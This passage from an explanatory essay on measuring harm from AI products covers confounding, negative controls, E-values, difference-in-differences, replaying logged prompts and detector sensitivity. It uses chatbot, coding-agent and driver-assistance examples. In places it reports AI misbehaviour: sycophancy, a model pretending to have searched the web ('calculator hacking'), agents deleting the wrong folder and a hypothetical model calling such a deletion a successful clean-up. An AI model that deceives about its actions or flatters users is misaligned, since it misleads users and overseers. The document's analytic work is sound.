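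The trial also measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on ChatGPT and problematic use. The researchers' main regressions for these outcomes controlled for how long each participant used ChatGPT. With that adjustment, people in the voice groups reported less loneliness, less dependence and less problematic use than people in the text group. Longer use of the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use.

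The researchers assigned participants to a mode before they used ChatGPT, and the mode may have changed how long they used it. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic. Controlling for time is meant to account for differences between heavy and light users, but if an engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking for hours, comparing people who talked for the same number of hours leaves out that harm.

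The adjustment can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to text and 1,000 to voice, and half of each group is lonely at the start. Lonely people use the chatbot heavily in either mode. The others use it lightly if assigned to text, but half of those assigned to voice use it heavily because it is fun. By the end, 20% of the lonely people and 4% of the others have become dependent in both modes.

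| Assigned mode | Use | People | Became dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Heavy | 500 | 100 (20%) |
| Text | Light | 500 | 20 (4%) |
| Voice | Heavy | 750 | 110 (14.7%) |
| Voice | Light | 250 | 10 (4%) |

In each mode 120 people become dependent, so the simple comparison is right. Comparing only heavy users makes voice look protective, because the heavy voice users include 250 cheerful people who would have been light users of text. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would fix this example, but it wouldn't help if heavy use had a cause that no questionnaire covered, such as a break-up in the second week.

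When a study assigns the feature to users, an analyst can always compare the groups without adjustment. With logs, the analyst has to choose what to adjust for. Adjusting for the number of commands in a session, for example, can hide harm from auto-run. Longer sessions have more chances to go wrong, but session length is partly a result of the mode. If auto-run doubles losses only because the agent runs twice as many commands, the two modes will look equally safe when the analyst compares sessions with equal numbers of commands. The length of the task the user requested is a confounder, so the analyst can adjust for that instead.

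Ratings of expertise have the same problem. The model in Anthropic's study rated users partly by whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. Users may have fewer chances to correct the agent in auto-run mode, so the same person could get a different rating. A session that ends in disaster may also lower its user's rating. The company could avoid both errors by rating expertise from the user's earlier sessions.

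### Crash rates with driver assistance

Car makers faced the problem of users choosing whether to use a feature before AI companies did, and their cars often record when the feature is on. Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. From 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures for the distance its cars travelled between crashes with Autopilot on and with it off.

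Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, examined the figures from mid-2018 to early 2021, in which cars with Autopilot on averaged 43% fewer crashes per mile than cars using only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. But drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are rarer. In a study of 28 instrumented cars, 93% of the distance driven on Autopilot was on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of the distance driven without it. A larger study of American drivers found about twice as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them.

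Goodall used these numbers to estimate what the rates would have been if both groups had driven on the national mix of roads, with 28% of miles on freeways. For the first quarter of 2021, this adjustment raised the Autopilot rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles, but the rate without Autopilot only from 48.8 to 49.5. Averaged over all the quarters, the crash rate with Autopilot was 43% lower before the adjustment and 10% lower after it. In two quarters of 2019, the adjusted rate was higher with Autopilot than without it.

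The remaining 10% isn't a reliable estimate either. Goodall points out that some safety features don't work in rain or snow, and that drivers often switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving the freeway, which are both riskier than staying in a lane. Tesla counted a crash against Autopilot if the system had been on within the last five seconds, but this rule addresses only part of the problem. The adjustment also relied on a few cars around Boston and treated every road with a limit of 55 mph or more as a freeway, so it could have removed too much or too little of the difference. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) adds that Tesla revised its past reports in January 2022, which changed the figures the adjustment started from.

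Newer systems have produced much larger differences. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence for European regulators, covers nearly 2 billion miles driven in 2025 with the more advanced Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Cars using the system had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the class of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Road type, which explained most of the old Autopilot difference, can't explain all of this one. But Tesla acknowledges that it didn't control for traffic, weather or time of day, and describes the results as associations rather than causal estimates. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman criticizes similar Tesla figures, arguing that the drivers, vehicles and locations also differed, and that "highway" may not include the same roads in each group.

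Driverless taxis avoid part of the problem because no driver can switch the system off just before a difficult turn and have the crash counted as human driving. Their operators still choose where the cars run, though. Comparisons with human drivers are also difficult because the two groups' crashes fall under different reporting requirements, as *Rise of the machines*, a study of highly automated vehicles, explains. The study used federally required reports for the automated vehicles' crashes and state databases of police reports for the human drivers' crashes.

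### Looking for reasons the log left out

Supporters of adjustment have several ways to look for confounding that their logs don't record, or to judge how strong it would have to be to change their conclusions.

#### Negative controls

Insurers' research on Nissan's ProPILOT Assist shows how useful a negative control can be. The system keeps the car in its lane and a set distance behind the car ahead. In December 2019 the Highway Loss Data Institute in the US wrote that early evidence showed the system was preventing crashes. Its 2021 analysis of insurance claims found no benefit beyond that of automatic emergency braking. But claims data don't distinguish highways from car parks, so they could have hidden a benefit on the roads where drivers use the system.

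*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used police reports from 17 states. On freeways and similar roads, Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist and emergency braking had 0.74 times the rear-end crash rate of Rogues with emergency braking alone (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.00). On roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where people seldom use ProPILOT Assist, the ratio was even lower, at 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80). The system can't prevent crashes while it is off, so something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible.

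Headlights are one possible explanation for the difference in crashes between Rogues with and without ProPILOT Assist. IIHS (2024) explains that Rogues with the feature were more likely to have the better headlights, and that the difference in crashes where cars left their lane was greatest in the dark. The owners who paid for the option may also have been more careful drivers.

A negative control can itself be confounded. Cicchino knew each group's total mileage but not how much of it was on slow roads. If owners of ProPILOT Assist drove mostly on freeways, they would have had fewer crashes on slow roads because they seldom drove there, and the figures would understate any benefit on freeways. The feature could also have affected crashes on slow roads, since its cruise control works at low speeds.

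For this reason, a negative control can cast doubt on an estimate, but using it to correct the estimate is risky. Dividing 0.74 by 0.57 gives 1.3 (interval roughly 0.8 to 2.0), which would mean that ProPILOT Assist increased rear-end crashes on freeways by 30%. That correction is valid only if the hidden differences affect crashes equally on both kinds of road, and good headlights may not matter as much on a lit city street as on a dark freeway.

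#### Comparing similar features

The analyst can compare two features that attract similar people, rather than comparing people who chose a feature with people who didn't. ChatGPT had two voice modes in late 2024. Standard Voice Mode turned speech into text, generated a written answer and read it out, while Advanced Voice Mode used a single model that processed sound directly. Users of both had chosen to talk aloud. Phang and colleagues found that their classifiers activated slightly more often in Standard than in Advanced conversations, but this difference was small compared with the gap between voice and text. So the more lifelike technology doesn't seem to have caused that gap. However, Advanced Voice Mode was new, and they suggest that people may not yet have been used to it.

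The company could compare auto-run in the same way with a setting that lets the agent edit files without asking but not run commands. Users of both settings have accepted some loss of control. This would measure the difference between the two settings, but not how either compares with requiring the agent to ask first. If both doubled the risk of losing data, the comparison would show no difference in that risk.

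A feature may also come with other features. Cicchino had planned to compare rear-end crashes in BMWs with and without adaptive cruise control, but the cars with it also had a better emergency braking system, which used a camera as well as radar. Cicchino couldn't separate the effects of the two systems using the records, so she dropped the comparison.

#### Comparing users with themselves

Many people use auto-run in some sessions and ask-first in others. Comparing each person's sessions in the two modes removes the influence of anything about that person that stays constant, such as temperament or a long-standing habit of making backups, even if the log doesn't record it. This is an advantage over ordinary adjustment, and it deals well with the worry that cautious people avoid auto-run.

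Comparing users with themselves does not remove bias from reasons for using auto-run that change between sessions. In the log of 200,000 sessions, 10% of auto-run sessions and 70% of ask-first sessions were high-stakes. If every user had that same pattern, this comparison would give the crude risk ratio of 0.52 again, and auto-run would still look safer even though it doubles the risk. People also use auto-run more as they gain experience, so a person's auto-run sessions tend to be later and more skilful.

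Losses also affect which mode people use next. Suppose both modes carry a risk of 1 loss per 100 sessions, and everyone starts in auto-run but switches permanently to ask-first after a first loss. Each user has 200 sessions. Only people who switched have sessions in both modes, and all of them lost data in auto-run. On average they reach that loss after about 69 sessions, so their auto-run rate is about 1.45 losses per 100 sessions, compared with 1 per 100 after switching. Auto-run therefore appears 45% riskier, even though the risk is the same in both modes.

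Phang and colleagues followed heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode over time. For each user with at least 14 days of activity, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users showed more and more emotional cues. The researchers could not tell whether the model had caused the increase or whether something had happened in those users' lives.

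#### The E-value

When no check can rule out a hidden confounder, the analyst can still calculate how strong it would need to be to explain the result. The E-value is a popular measure of this and serves the same purpose as the Rosenbaum bounds that Kireyev used. Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) explain in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* that it grew out of a 1959 argument by Cornfield and colleagues about smoking. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Another trait could explain all of that difference only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found such a trait.

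Suppose a hidden factor is a times as common in auto-run sessions as in ask-first sessions, and multiplies the risk of losing data by b. It can then inflate the risk ratio by at most:

a × b / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the strength at which a and b, if equal, could account for the whole of an observed risk ratio RR. Setting both to E and solving E² / (2E − 1) = RR gives:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

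For the adjusted risk ratio of 2 in the running example, E is 2 + √2, or 3.41. A hidden factor could explain away the result if, beyond what the recorded stakes account for, it were 3.41 times as common in auto-run sessions and multiplied the risk by 3.41. For a ratio below 1, the analyst computes E from its reciprocal.

The E-value of 3.41 overstates how robust the result is. The interval around the estimate ran from about 1.3 to 3.2, and the E-value for 1.3 is only 1.9, so a much weaker factor could make the result compatible with no effect. The factor's associations with harm and with auto-run also needn't be equally strong. A factor that multiplied the risk by ten would need to be only 2.25 times as common in auto-run sessions to explain away the estimate. In the example, high stakes multiplied the risk by ten, and high-stakes work was seven times as common in ask-first sessions. A company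 that has found one confounder that large can't easily dismiss the possibility of another.

People also disagree about what a given E-value means. Xiang and colleagues took results from four published studies and asked four chatbots whether hidden confounding could explain them. One study, on weight loss and back pain, had called its findings moderately robust, and its weakest result had an E-value of 1.32. Three of the chatbots described confounding as a possible explanation for that result, while Claude described it as highly likely.

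Even a large E-value may be weak evidence against confounding, as the ChatGPT logs show. If the classifiers' ratios of 3 to 10 are read as risk ratios, their E-values run from 5.4 to 19.5. The excess disappeared when researchers assigned the mode at random, although a confounder that strong would seem far-fetched in most medical research. A wish for an emotional conversation could easily be that strong, because it gives people a reason to choose voice and largely determines what they talk about.

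## Whether a model version can be separated from its time

When a company replaces a model for everyone at once, the log has no same-day sessions for comparing the old and new versions, so a change in harm may have other causes. News of the launch may attract new users, or students may return from their holidays with different tasks. The company may also tighten a filter that week or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model.

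### Signs of disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Who's in Charge?*, which studied whether conversations with Anthropic's Claude could lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation for this risk, which they call "disempowerment potential", from none to severe. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, counts as severe.

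The researchers' main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, which is too short a period to show a trend. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time, so older ones were unavailable. It keeps conversations longer if the user gave them a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers therefore sampled more than 500,000 rated interactions, stratified by month, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

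The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period but stayed below 10%. The sharp increase around June 2025 came shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the timing alone does not show that the new models caused it.

Sharma and colleagues first considered whether people had started to talk about riskier subjects. The six topics with the most disempowerment potential all became more common. But the rate of disempowerment potential also rose within those topics, so the change in subjects can't fully explain the increase.

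They also conclude that the release alone can't fully explain the rise, because it built up over several months instead of jumping at the release. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since users may take weeks to move to a new model or to discover what it will go along with, so a version's own effect could build up slowly too.

The hardest explanation to exclude is a change in who rates conversations and why. Signs of vulnerability, such as a personal crisis, became much more common in the sample. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations. Better models could also have raised the rate of disempowerment potential by giving people less to complain about. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 400 of them to complain about basic failures, and 30 of the other 600 show disempowerment potential. The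 overall rate is 3%. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the same 30 conversations are 4.3% of the remaining 700. Looking within topics wouldn't reveal this, because basic failures happen in every topic.

Using rated conversations breaks the rule that inclusion in a cohort must not depend on what happened later. Users decide whether to rate a conversation after seeing how it went, and Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average. The researchers correctly state that their data don't support attributing the rise to any model version.

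A company could avoid relying on ratings by classifying a random sample of all conversations each month and keeping only the counts when it deletes the text. It would have to decide in advance which harms to count, since it couldn't check the deleted conversations for others later.

### Projecting the earlier trend

Comparing average rates before and after a change is unreliable, even when the difference is enormous. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that 10 independent software projects all became more active after adopting OpenHands, an AI coding agent. Among projects with at most six commits (saved changes to the code) beforehand, the median increase was 5,483%. A project with so few commits has barely begun and would probably have grown fast with any tool, so the paper is right to present these figures as descriptions rather than effects of the agent.

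An interrupted time series uses the earlier trend to predict what would have happened without the change. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) applies this design to AI adoption in open-source projects. A simple version for a model release is:

Rate = β₀ + β₁ × PreTime + β₂ × Post + β₃ × PostTime

PreTime runs from −6 to −1 over the six months before the release and is 0 afterwards. Post is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. PostTime is 0 until the release month and then counts the months since. The coefficient β₂ is the jump at the release, and β₃ − β₁ is the change in slope.

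Suppose the rate of flagged conversations climbs steadily from 3.0 to 4.0 per 1,000 over the six months before a release, then from 5.2 to 6.2 over the next six. The averages are 3.5 and 5.7, a difference of 2.2. But the rate was already rising by 0.2 a month, and would have averaged 4.7 in the second six months if that had continued. So the jump at the release is only 1.0, and the rate rises at the same pace afterward.

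Subtracting the trend from before the release removes any influence that was already growing at a steady pace, such as a gradual shift towards riskier topics, but not one that started in the same month as the new version. It also assumes that the old trend would have continued in a straight line, which becomes less believable with each month after the release. A slow rise like the one in the Claude data would appear mostly as a change in slope, and over several months many other things could have changed the slope.

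### Comparing the days around a release

An analyst can limit the comparison to a few days on either side of the release, so users and their tasks have little time to change. A large chatbot has enough conversations in a day to measure common problems precisely. But the window has to be long enough for the harm to appear, so this design is of little use for emotional dependence, or for lost files that users discover two months later.

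A short window also makes the result depend more on which days are compared. The flattering GPT-4o update reached everyone on a Friday, and OpenAI changed its system prompt that Sunday night. Comparing those three days with the preceding Monday to Wednesday would mix the update's effect with the difference between weekend and weekday conversations. Using the previous Friday to Sunday would match the days of the week, but that was Easter weekend, when conversations may also have differed from usual.

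The prompt change also complicates the end of the episode. By the time OpenAI restored the old model, it had already tried to correct the newer version's behaviour. OpenAI considers system prompts less influential than further training, which suggests that the distortion was limited, but OpenAI doesn't say how large it was.

Harm rates can also change a lot while the model version stays the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, including forbidden sexual content and lying about the use of tools. For the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was deployed than it changed from one model to the next. The change between models was larger only for the categories that varied most. OpenAI adjusted system prompts and other settings during these periods,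 so the version's name didn't describe a fixed system. An analyst who sees a rate shift by 20% in the week of a release should first check how often it shifts that much in other weeks.

### Comparing users who have moved with users who haven't

During a staged release, some users have the new version while others don't. Suppose that software flags these numbers of conversations per 1,000:

| Users | Before the first stage | After it | Change |
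|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to the new version | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Not yet moved | 4 | 5 | +1 |

The rate rose by 1 even among people who still had the old version. If the others would have had the same rise anyway, the new version added only 1 per 1,000, not 2:

(6 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 1

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that changes both groups' rates by the same amount, such as a news story or a new filter. The groups don't have to start at the same rate, because each is compared with its own past. They do have to satisfy the parallel trends assumption, which is that without the new version their average rates would have changed equally:

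E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | moved] = E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | not yet moved]

Nobody can observe the left side, because the moved users did get the new version. Analysts therefore check whether the two groups' rates rose and fell together in earlier months. This check can expose a bad comparison, but groups that pass it may still diverge for reasons other than the new version. If the company moves its paying customers first, and those customers start giving the agent longer tasks the same week, their rate might have risen by 2 even without the new version. Randomizing the rollout order would prevent such differences, except those due to chance.

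When the groups start at different rates, the answer also depends on how the analyst measures change. Suppose flagged conversations rise from 8 to 10 per 1,000 among users moved to the new version, and from 4 to 5 per 1,000 among the others. If both groups would have risen by the same number per 1,000 without the new version, it added 1 per 1,000. If both would have risen by the same percentage, it added nothing, because the other group's 25% growth would also take 8 to 10. The analyst has to justify one assumption or the other.

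Rollouts with several stages can also mislead an analyst when the new version's effect grows over time. Suppose the version adds 1 flagged conversation per 1,000 in a user's first week with it, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. Group A switches to it in week 1 and group B in week 3. Between weeks 2 and 3, B's rate rises by 1 because B has just switched. A's rate also rises by 1, from 2 extra conversations to 3, because the effect is still growing. An analyst who uses A as the comparison group will therefore find no effect. Two-way fixed effects, the regression economists traditionally used for staggered changes, can include such comparisons without the analyst noticing. Newer methods avoid this by comparing users who have switched only with users who haven't switched yet.

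Once the last group of users moves to the new model version, nobody is left on the old one for comparison. A two-week rollout can therefore reveal only the effects that appear within two weeks, unless the company keeps some users on the old version.

### AI coding tools and code quality

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses staggered adoption to study whether Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, makes software worse. The researchers found 806 open-source projects that had added a Cursor settings file and treated the file's date as the adoption date. They compared these with 1,380 projects that never adopted Cursor, matched on programming language and six months of earlier activity so that a growing project wouldn't be paired with a fading one.

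They then used the projects that hadn't adopted Cursor yet, or never did, to predict what each adopter's figures would have been without it. The prediction combined each project's usual level, the changes common to all projects in a given month, and measurements such as the project's age and size. The estimated effect is the average gap between the actual figures and these predictions.

After adoption, warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%. Both increases lasted. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, but the gain in speed disappeared after that.

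Most of the extra warnings seem to come from there being more code, so the rise doesn't mean that each line got worse. In a separate model that accounts for the growing amount of code, He and colleagues found no clear effect of Cursor on warnings and a rise of about 9% in complexity. A warning may also be a false alarm, so warnings are signs of future trouble, not counts of harm.

They found no significant difference in trend between adopters and other projects from six months to two months before adoption. They left out the last month before adoption because developers may have tried Cursor before adding the settings file. But a team might adopt Cursor on the day it starts a large new feature. The code would then become more complicated from that month on with or without Cursor, and data from the earlier months would not show this. The increases in warnings and complexity were larger in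 projects where the people who had edited the Cursor settings wrote at least 80% of the commits. We would expect this if Cursor were responsible, but a team working on a big feature might also both use the tool heavily and write complicated code.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied newer tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, which can propose whole sets of changes by themselves. It found similar increases, of about 18% in warnings and 39% in complexity. The earlier months were more of a problem in this study, because among the 117 projects that had already used an AI editor, complexity was significantly higher than predicted two months before an agent's first visible contribution. Either those projects were already changing in a way that the comparison group was not, or they had been using agents without leaving a trace. Agarwal and colleagues call these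 early differences concerning, but don't think they are common enough to show a clear violation of parallel trends.

The rule for including projects raises another doubt because it favours adopters that stayed busy, and busy projects accumulate code, complexity and warnings. An adopter needed at least 10 sets of changes from agents, most of which it would have received after adopting. This leaves out teams that tried an agent once and gave up. Comparison projects had no such requirement.

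The wider evidence on quality is mixed. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) notes that some controlled studies found no significant increase in security vulnerabilities in code written with AI. The size of the Cursor estimates is therefore less certain than their narrow error margins suggest, but they are far more informative than comparing each project with its own past.

### Routers that choose the model

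Even when two models are in service on the same day, the company's software may decide which one answers. Routers can send harder queries to a larger model, the problem that Frauen and colleagues describe, but they can also choose a model based directly on signs of risk. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. It was doing so by October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

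Suppose a service with a fast model and a reasoning model has a million conversations a month, and 10,000 of them involve acute distress. In ordinary conversations, each model gives a harmful reply once per 1,000. When the user is in acute distress, the fast model does so 50 times per 1,000 and the reasoning model 25 times. The company then starts sending every conversation that involves acute distress to the reasoning model.

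| Period | Model | Conversations | Harmful replies | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Fast | 910,000 | 1,400 | 1.5 |
| Before | Reasoning | 90,000 | 90 | 1.0 |
| After | Fast | 900,000 | 900 | 1.0 |
| After | Reasoning | 100,000 | 340 | 3.4 |

The reasoning model is never worse than the fast one and is twice as safe for people in distress, but after the change it seems more than three times as dangerous. Neither model has changed over time, but the fast model seems to improve by a third and the reasoning model seems to get much worse. The new rule prevented 250 harmful replies, which the analyst can see only by adding up the harmful replies from both models.

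Adjusting for distress wouldn't make the models comparable after the change, because the fast model no longer handles any distressed conversations. If the router scores each conversation for distress and the company logs the scores, the analyst could compare conversations just above the cut-off with those just below it. These should be nearly alike apart from the model that answered, but the result would apply only to borderline cases.

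The routing rule may also keep changing. GPT-5's router selected a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and the user's explicit wishes. OpenAI continuously retrained the router on signals such as users switching models, so the mix of conversations reaching each model could shift without announcement. Smaller models took over when users reached their usage limits, which would give those models a larger share of heavy users. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI rolled the router back about four months after launch.

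Claims about a new version's safety therefore depend on which conversations the company compared. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) credits work on the default model with a 65–80% reduction in responses that fall short of the behaviour the company wants. The new routing could have produced part of that reduction if OpenAI measured it in live traffic, but not if both versions answered the same messages.

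### Replaying logged prompts

A company can give two versions the same messages by replaying its own log. Williams and colleagues took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a new model write the next reply. They used an AI grader to check the replies for misbehaviour and forecast how the model would behave after release. After the release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model to test the forecast. Across four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

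Replay can divide a change in the harm rate into two parts. Write R(model, prompts) for the rate when a given model answers a given set of prompts. Then:

R(new, new) − R(old, old) = [R(new, old) − R(old, old)] + [R(new, new) − R(new, old)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the model while the prompts stay the same, and the second is the effect of the change in prompts. Suppose the rate of flagged conversations rose from 4 to 6 per 1,000 when everyone received a new version, and the new model produces 5 per 1,000 on the old prompts. The model then accounts for 1 of the 2 extra flagged conversations per 1,000, and the change in prompts accounts for the other. Unlike difference-in-differences, this method works even if the company moved everyone to the new version on the same day.

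According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast of a category's rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by at least that factor between models, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

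The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors arose because the replay didn't reproduce the live system accurately. Williams and colleagues estimate that without this problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. To measure a version's effect, a company should therefore replay the old model too, instead of comparing the new model's replayed answers with the old model's original ones. Flaws in the replay would then affect both versions and might partly cancel out.

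OpenAI's work on sycophancy gives some reason to trust tests with fixed messages. On a set of messages chosen because they might provoke a bad response, the sycophancy score was 64% lower for GPT-5's main model than for GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, the frequency of sycophancy fell by similar amounts, 69% and 75%. A score and a frequency are different measures, but a company relying on either would have concluded that GPT-5 was less sycophantic.

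#### What users would have done next

Replay keeps the user's messages fixed, but a new version may change what people write. Users who find that a model can handle larger jobs will give it larger jobs, some of them riskier. The formula above assigns the resulting harm to the prompts, even though that harm wouldn't have happened without the new version. So only part of the second bracket is confounding by time, and we can't tell how much from replay alone.

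Replay also omits a reply's effect on later messages in the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a risk of distorted beliefs usually escalated, as users sought agreement, received it and built on it. Suppose an old model challenged a user's suspicions from the start and the conversation soon moved on. A more agreeable model might have encouraged those suspicions for 50 messages, but replay would produce only one agreeable answer. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts when they simulated several turns, but they were predicting how often misbehavior occurs in single replies, not what happens to the people who read them.

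For a coding agent, the company must also simulate the computer the agent works on, since running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the company wants to measure. Williams and colleagues had another model generate the results of the agent's commands, giving it information from the original session and a copy of the code. At first, an AI judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time. With all the extra information, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Such a simulation could show how often a new version tries to delete a folder that the old version left alone, but not how often a user in ask-first mode would have refused permission.

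## Whether harms are found equally often in both groups

Even a fair comparison gives the wrong answer if the company finds a larger share of the harms in one group than in the other. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, but it doesn't prevent this problem, because a loss in auto-run mode may leave different traces from a loss in ask-first mode. The problem therefore applies equally to comparisons based on adjusted logs, planned experiments and chance variation.

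In medical research, "recall" usually refers to what people remember. In machine learning, it is the share of true cases that a detector finds, which epidemiologists call sensitivity. Using logs greatly reduces the problem of faulty memory but doesn't make detectors more sensitive.

### What people remember and report

Recall bias is error that arises when the groups being compared remember or report past events with different accuracy. For example, women with breast cancer may already have searched their memories for a cause, so when researchers ask about past exposures, they report more than women without cancer who had just as many. The exposures then look more dangerous than they are.

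A usage log largely removes this problem, because the software records the mode when the session opens, before anyone knows how it will end. If a user loses a week's work and later misremembers the mode, the entry stays the same. The entry can still be misleading, for instance if the user has written rules that let the agent run commands in ask-first mode, but that error doesn't depend on whether the user later loses data.

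When the company learns about harm from complaints, surveys or incident reports, the counts again depend on users' memory, and also on their willingness to report. At the adjusted rates from the running example, 9.2 losses per 10,000 sessions in auto-run and 4.6 in ask-first, an experiment with 100,000 sessions in each mode would produce about 92 losses in auto-run and 46 in ask-first. If half of the ask-first users who lose data complain but only a quarter of the auto-run users do, perhaps because the others are embarrassed that they ignored a warning, the company receives 23 complaints about each mode and sees no difference. The opposite pattern is just as plausible, because ask-first users approved the command that caused the loss and may be less willing to report it. If the shares are reversed, the company gets 46 auto-run complaints and about 12 ask-first complaints, and auto-run looks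 four times as dangerous as ask-first instead of twice.

Surveying a random sample from both groups is better than waiting for complaints. Soon after the session, the company should ask everyone the same specific question, such as whether any file is missing, without mentioning the mode. Even so, a news story about agents deleting files could lead auto-run users to blame the agent for files they had misplaced themselves.

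### What a detector finds

With millions of sessions, a company usually has software search the log for harm. Its sensitivity is the share of true harms it finds, and its specificity is the share of harmless sessions it correctly leaves unflagged. Together they determine the rate the company sees:

Observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term counts real harms that the detector finds, and the second counts false alarms. The table applies the formula to the running example, with rates per 10,000 sessions.

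| Detector | Auto-run | Ask-first | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.2 | 4.6 | 2.00 |
| 80% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity in both modes | 17.4 | 13.7 | 1.27 |
| 80% sensitivity, perfect specificity in both modes | 7.36 | 3.68 | 2.00 |
| 40% sensitivity in auto-run and 80% in ask-first, perfect specificity | 3.68 | 3.68 | 1.00 |

A detector with 99.9% specificity produces about 10 false alarms per 10,000 sessions in each mode, more than the number of real losses in either. Adding the same amount to both rates pulls their ratio towards 1. The risk difference changes less, from 4.6 to 3.7, because the false alarms cancel when the analyst subtracts one rate from the other. But the false alarms add noise, so an experiment would need about 180,000 sessions per group to detect the difference, compared with 51,000 for a perfect detector.

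If the detector raises no false alarms and misses the same share of losses in both modes, the observed ratio stays at 2. If it misses a larger share in one mode, the observed ratio can take almost any value. In the last row of the table, the detector finds only 40% of the losses in auto-run, and the observed effect disappears. At 30%, the observed rate in auto-run would be 2.76, making the more dangerous mode look safer.

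Unequal specificity can bias the comparison even more when harm is rare. Suppose auto-run has no effect, so both modes have 4.6 losses per 10,000 sessions, and the detector finds 80% of them. If it wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless auto-run sessions but only 0.1% of harmless ask-first sessions, the observed rates are 23.7 and 13.7 per 10,000. Auto-run then appears to raise the risk by 73% because the detector raises one more false alarm per 1,000 sessions in that mode.

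Developers often report overall accuracy, which is almost no help in estimating these errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, points out that a judge that accepts most answers will look accurate when most answers are correct, even if it can hardly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Similarly, a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% of auto-run sessions correctly.

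### Why a feature can change detection

Ask-first transcripts tend to contain more evidence of harm because the user sees each command and may refuse it, ask what it does, or write "that was the wrong folder" a minute after approving it. In auto-run mode, the user may not be watching. If the agent deletes the wrong folder and the session ends normally, the transcript contains a command that looks like any other. A detector that relies on users' reactions will therefore tend to miss more losses in auto-run mode and make it look safer than it is.

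A new model version can cause the same problem by writing differently. If the old version usually apologised after a mistake, developers may have tuned a classifier on transcripts full of apologies. The classifier could then miss more harms from a new version that describes a mistaken deletion as a successful clean-up. It could also raise false alarms if the new version apologises for trivial things.

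Some harms are hard to detect because the system caused them effectively. Sharma and colleagues searched Claude conversations for signs that users had actually been harmed. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. For the actions, the evidence was often regret, as when people sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote that it "wasn't me". But most users with distorted beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret. A more persuasive model could therefore do more harm while leaving less regret in the log. The researchers treat their figures as a probable lower bound, since users may recognise a harm later and never return to mention it.

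The feature may also affect which sessions get examined. Anthropic's comparison of permission modes in Claude Code covered only sessions that its safety systems had flagged. If those systems are more likely to flag a harmful session in one mode than in the other, the flagged sessions from the two modes aren't comparable, even if a model reviews them carefully afterwards.

### How well language models detect harm

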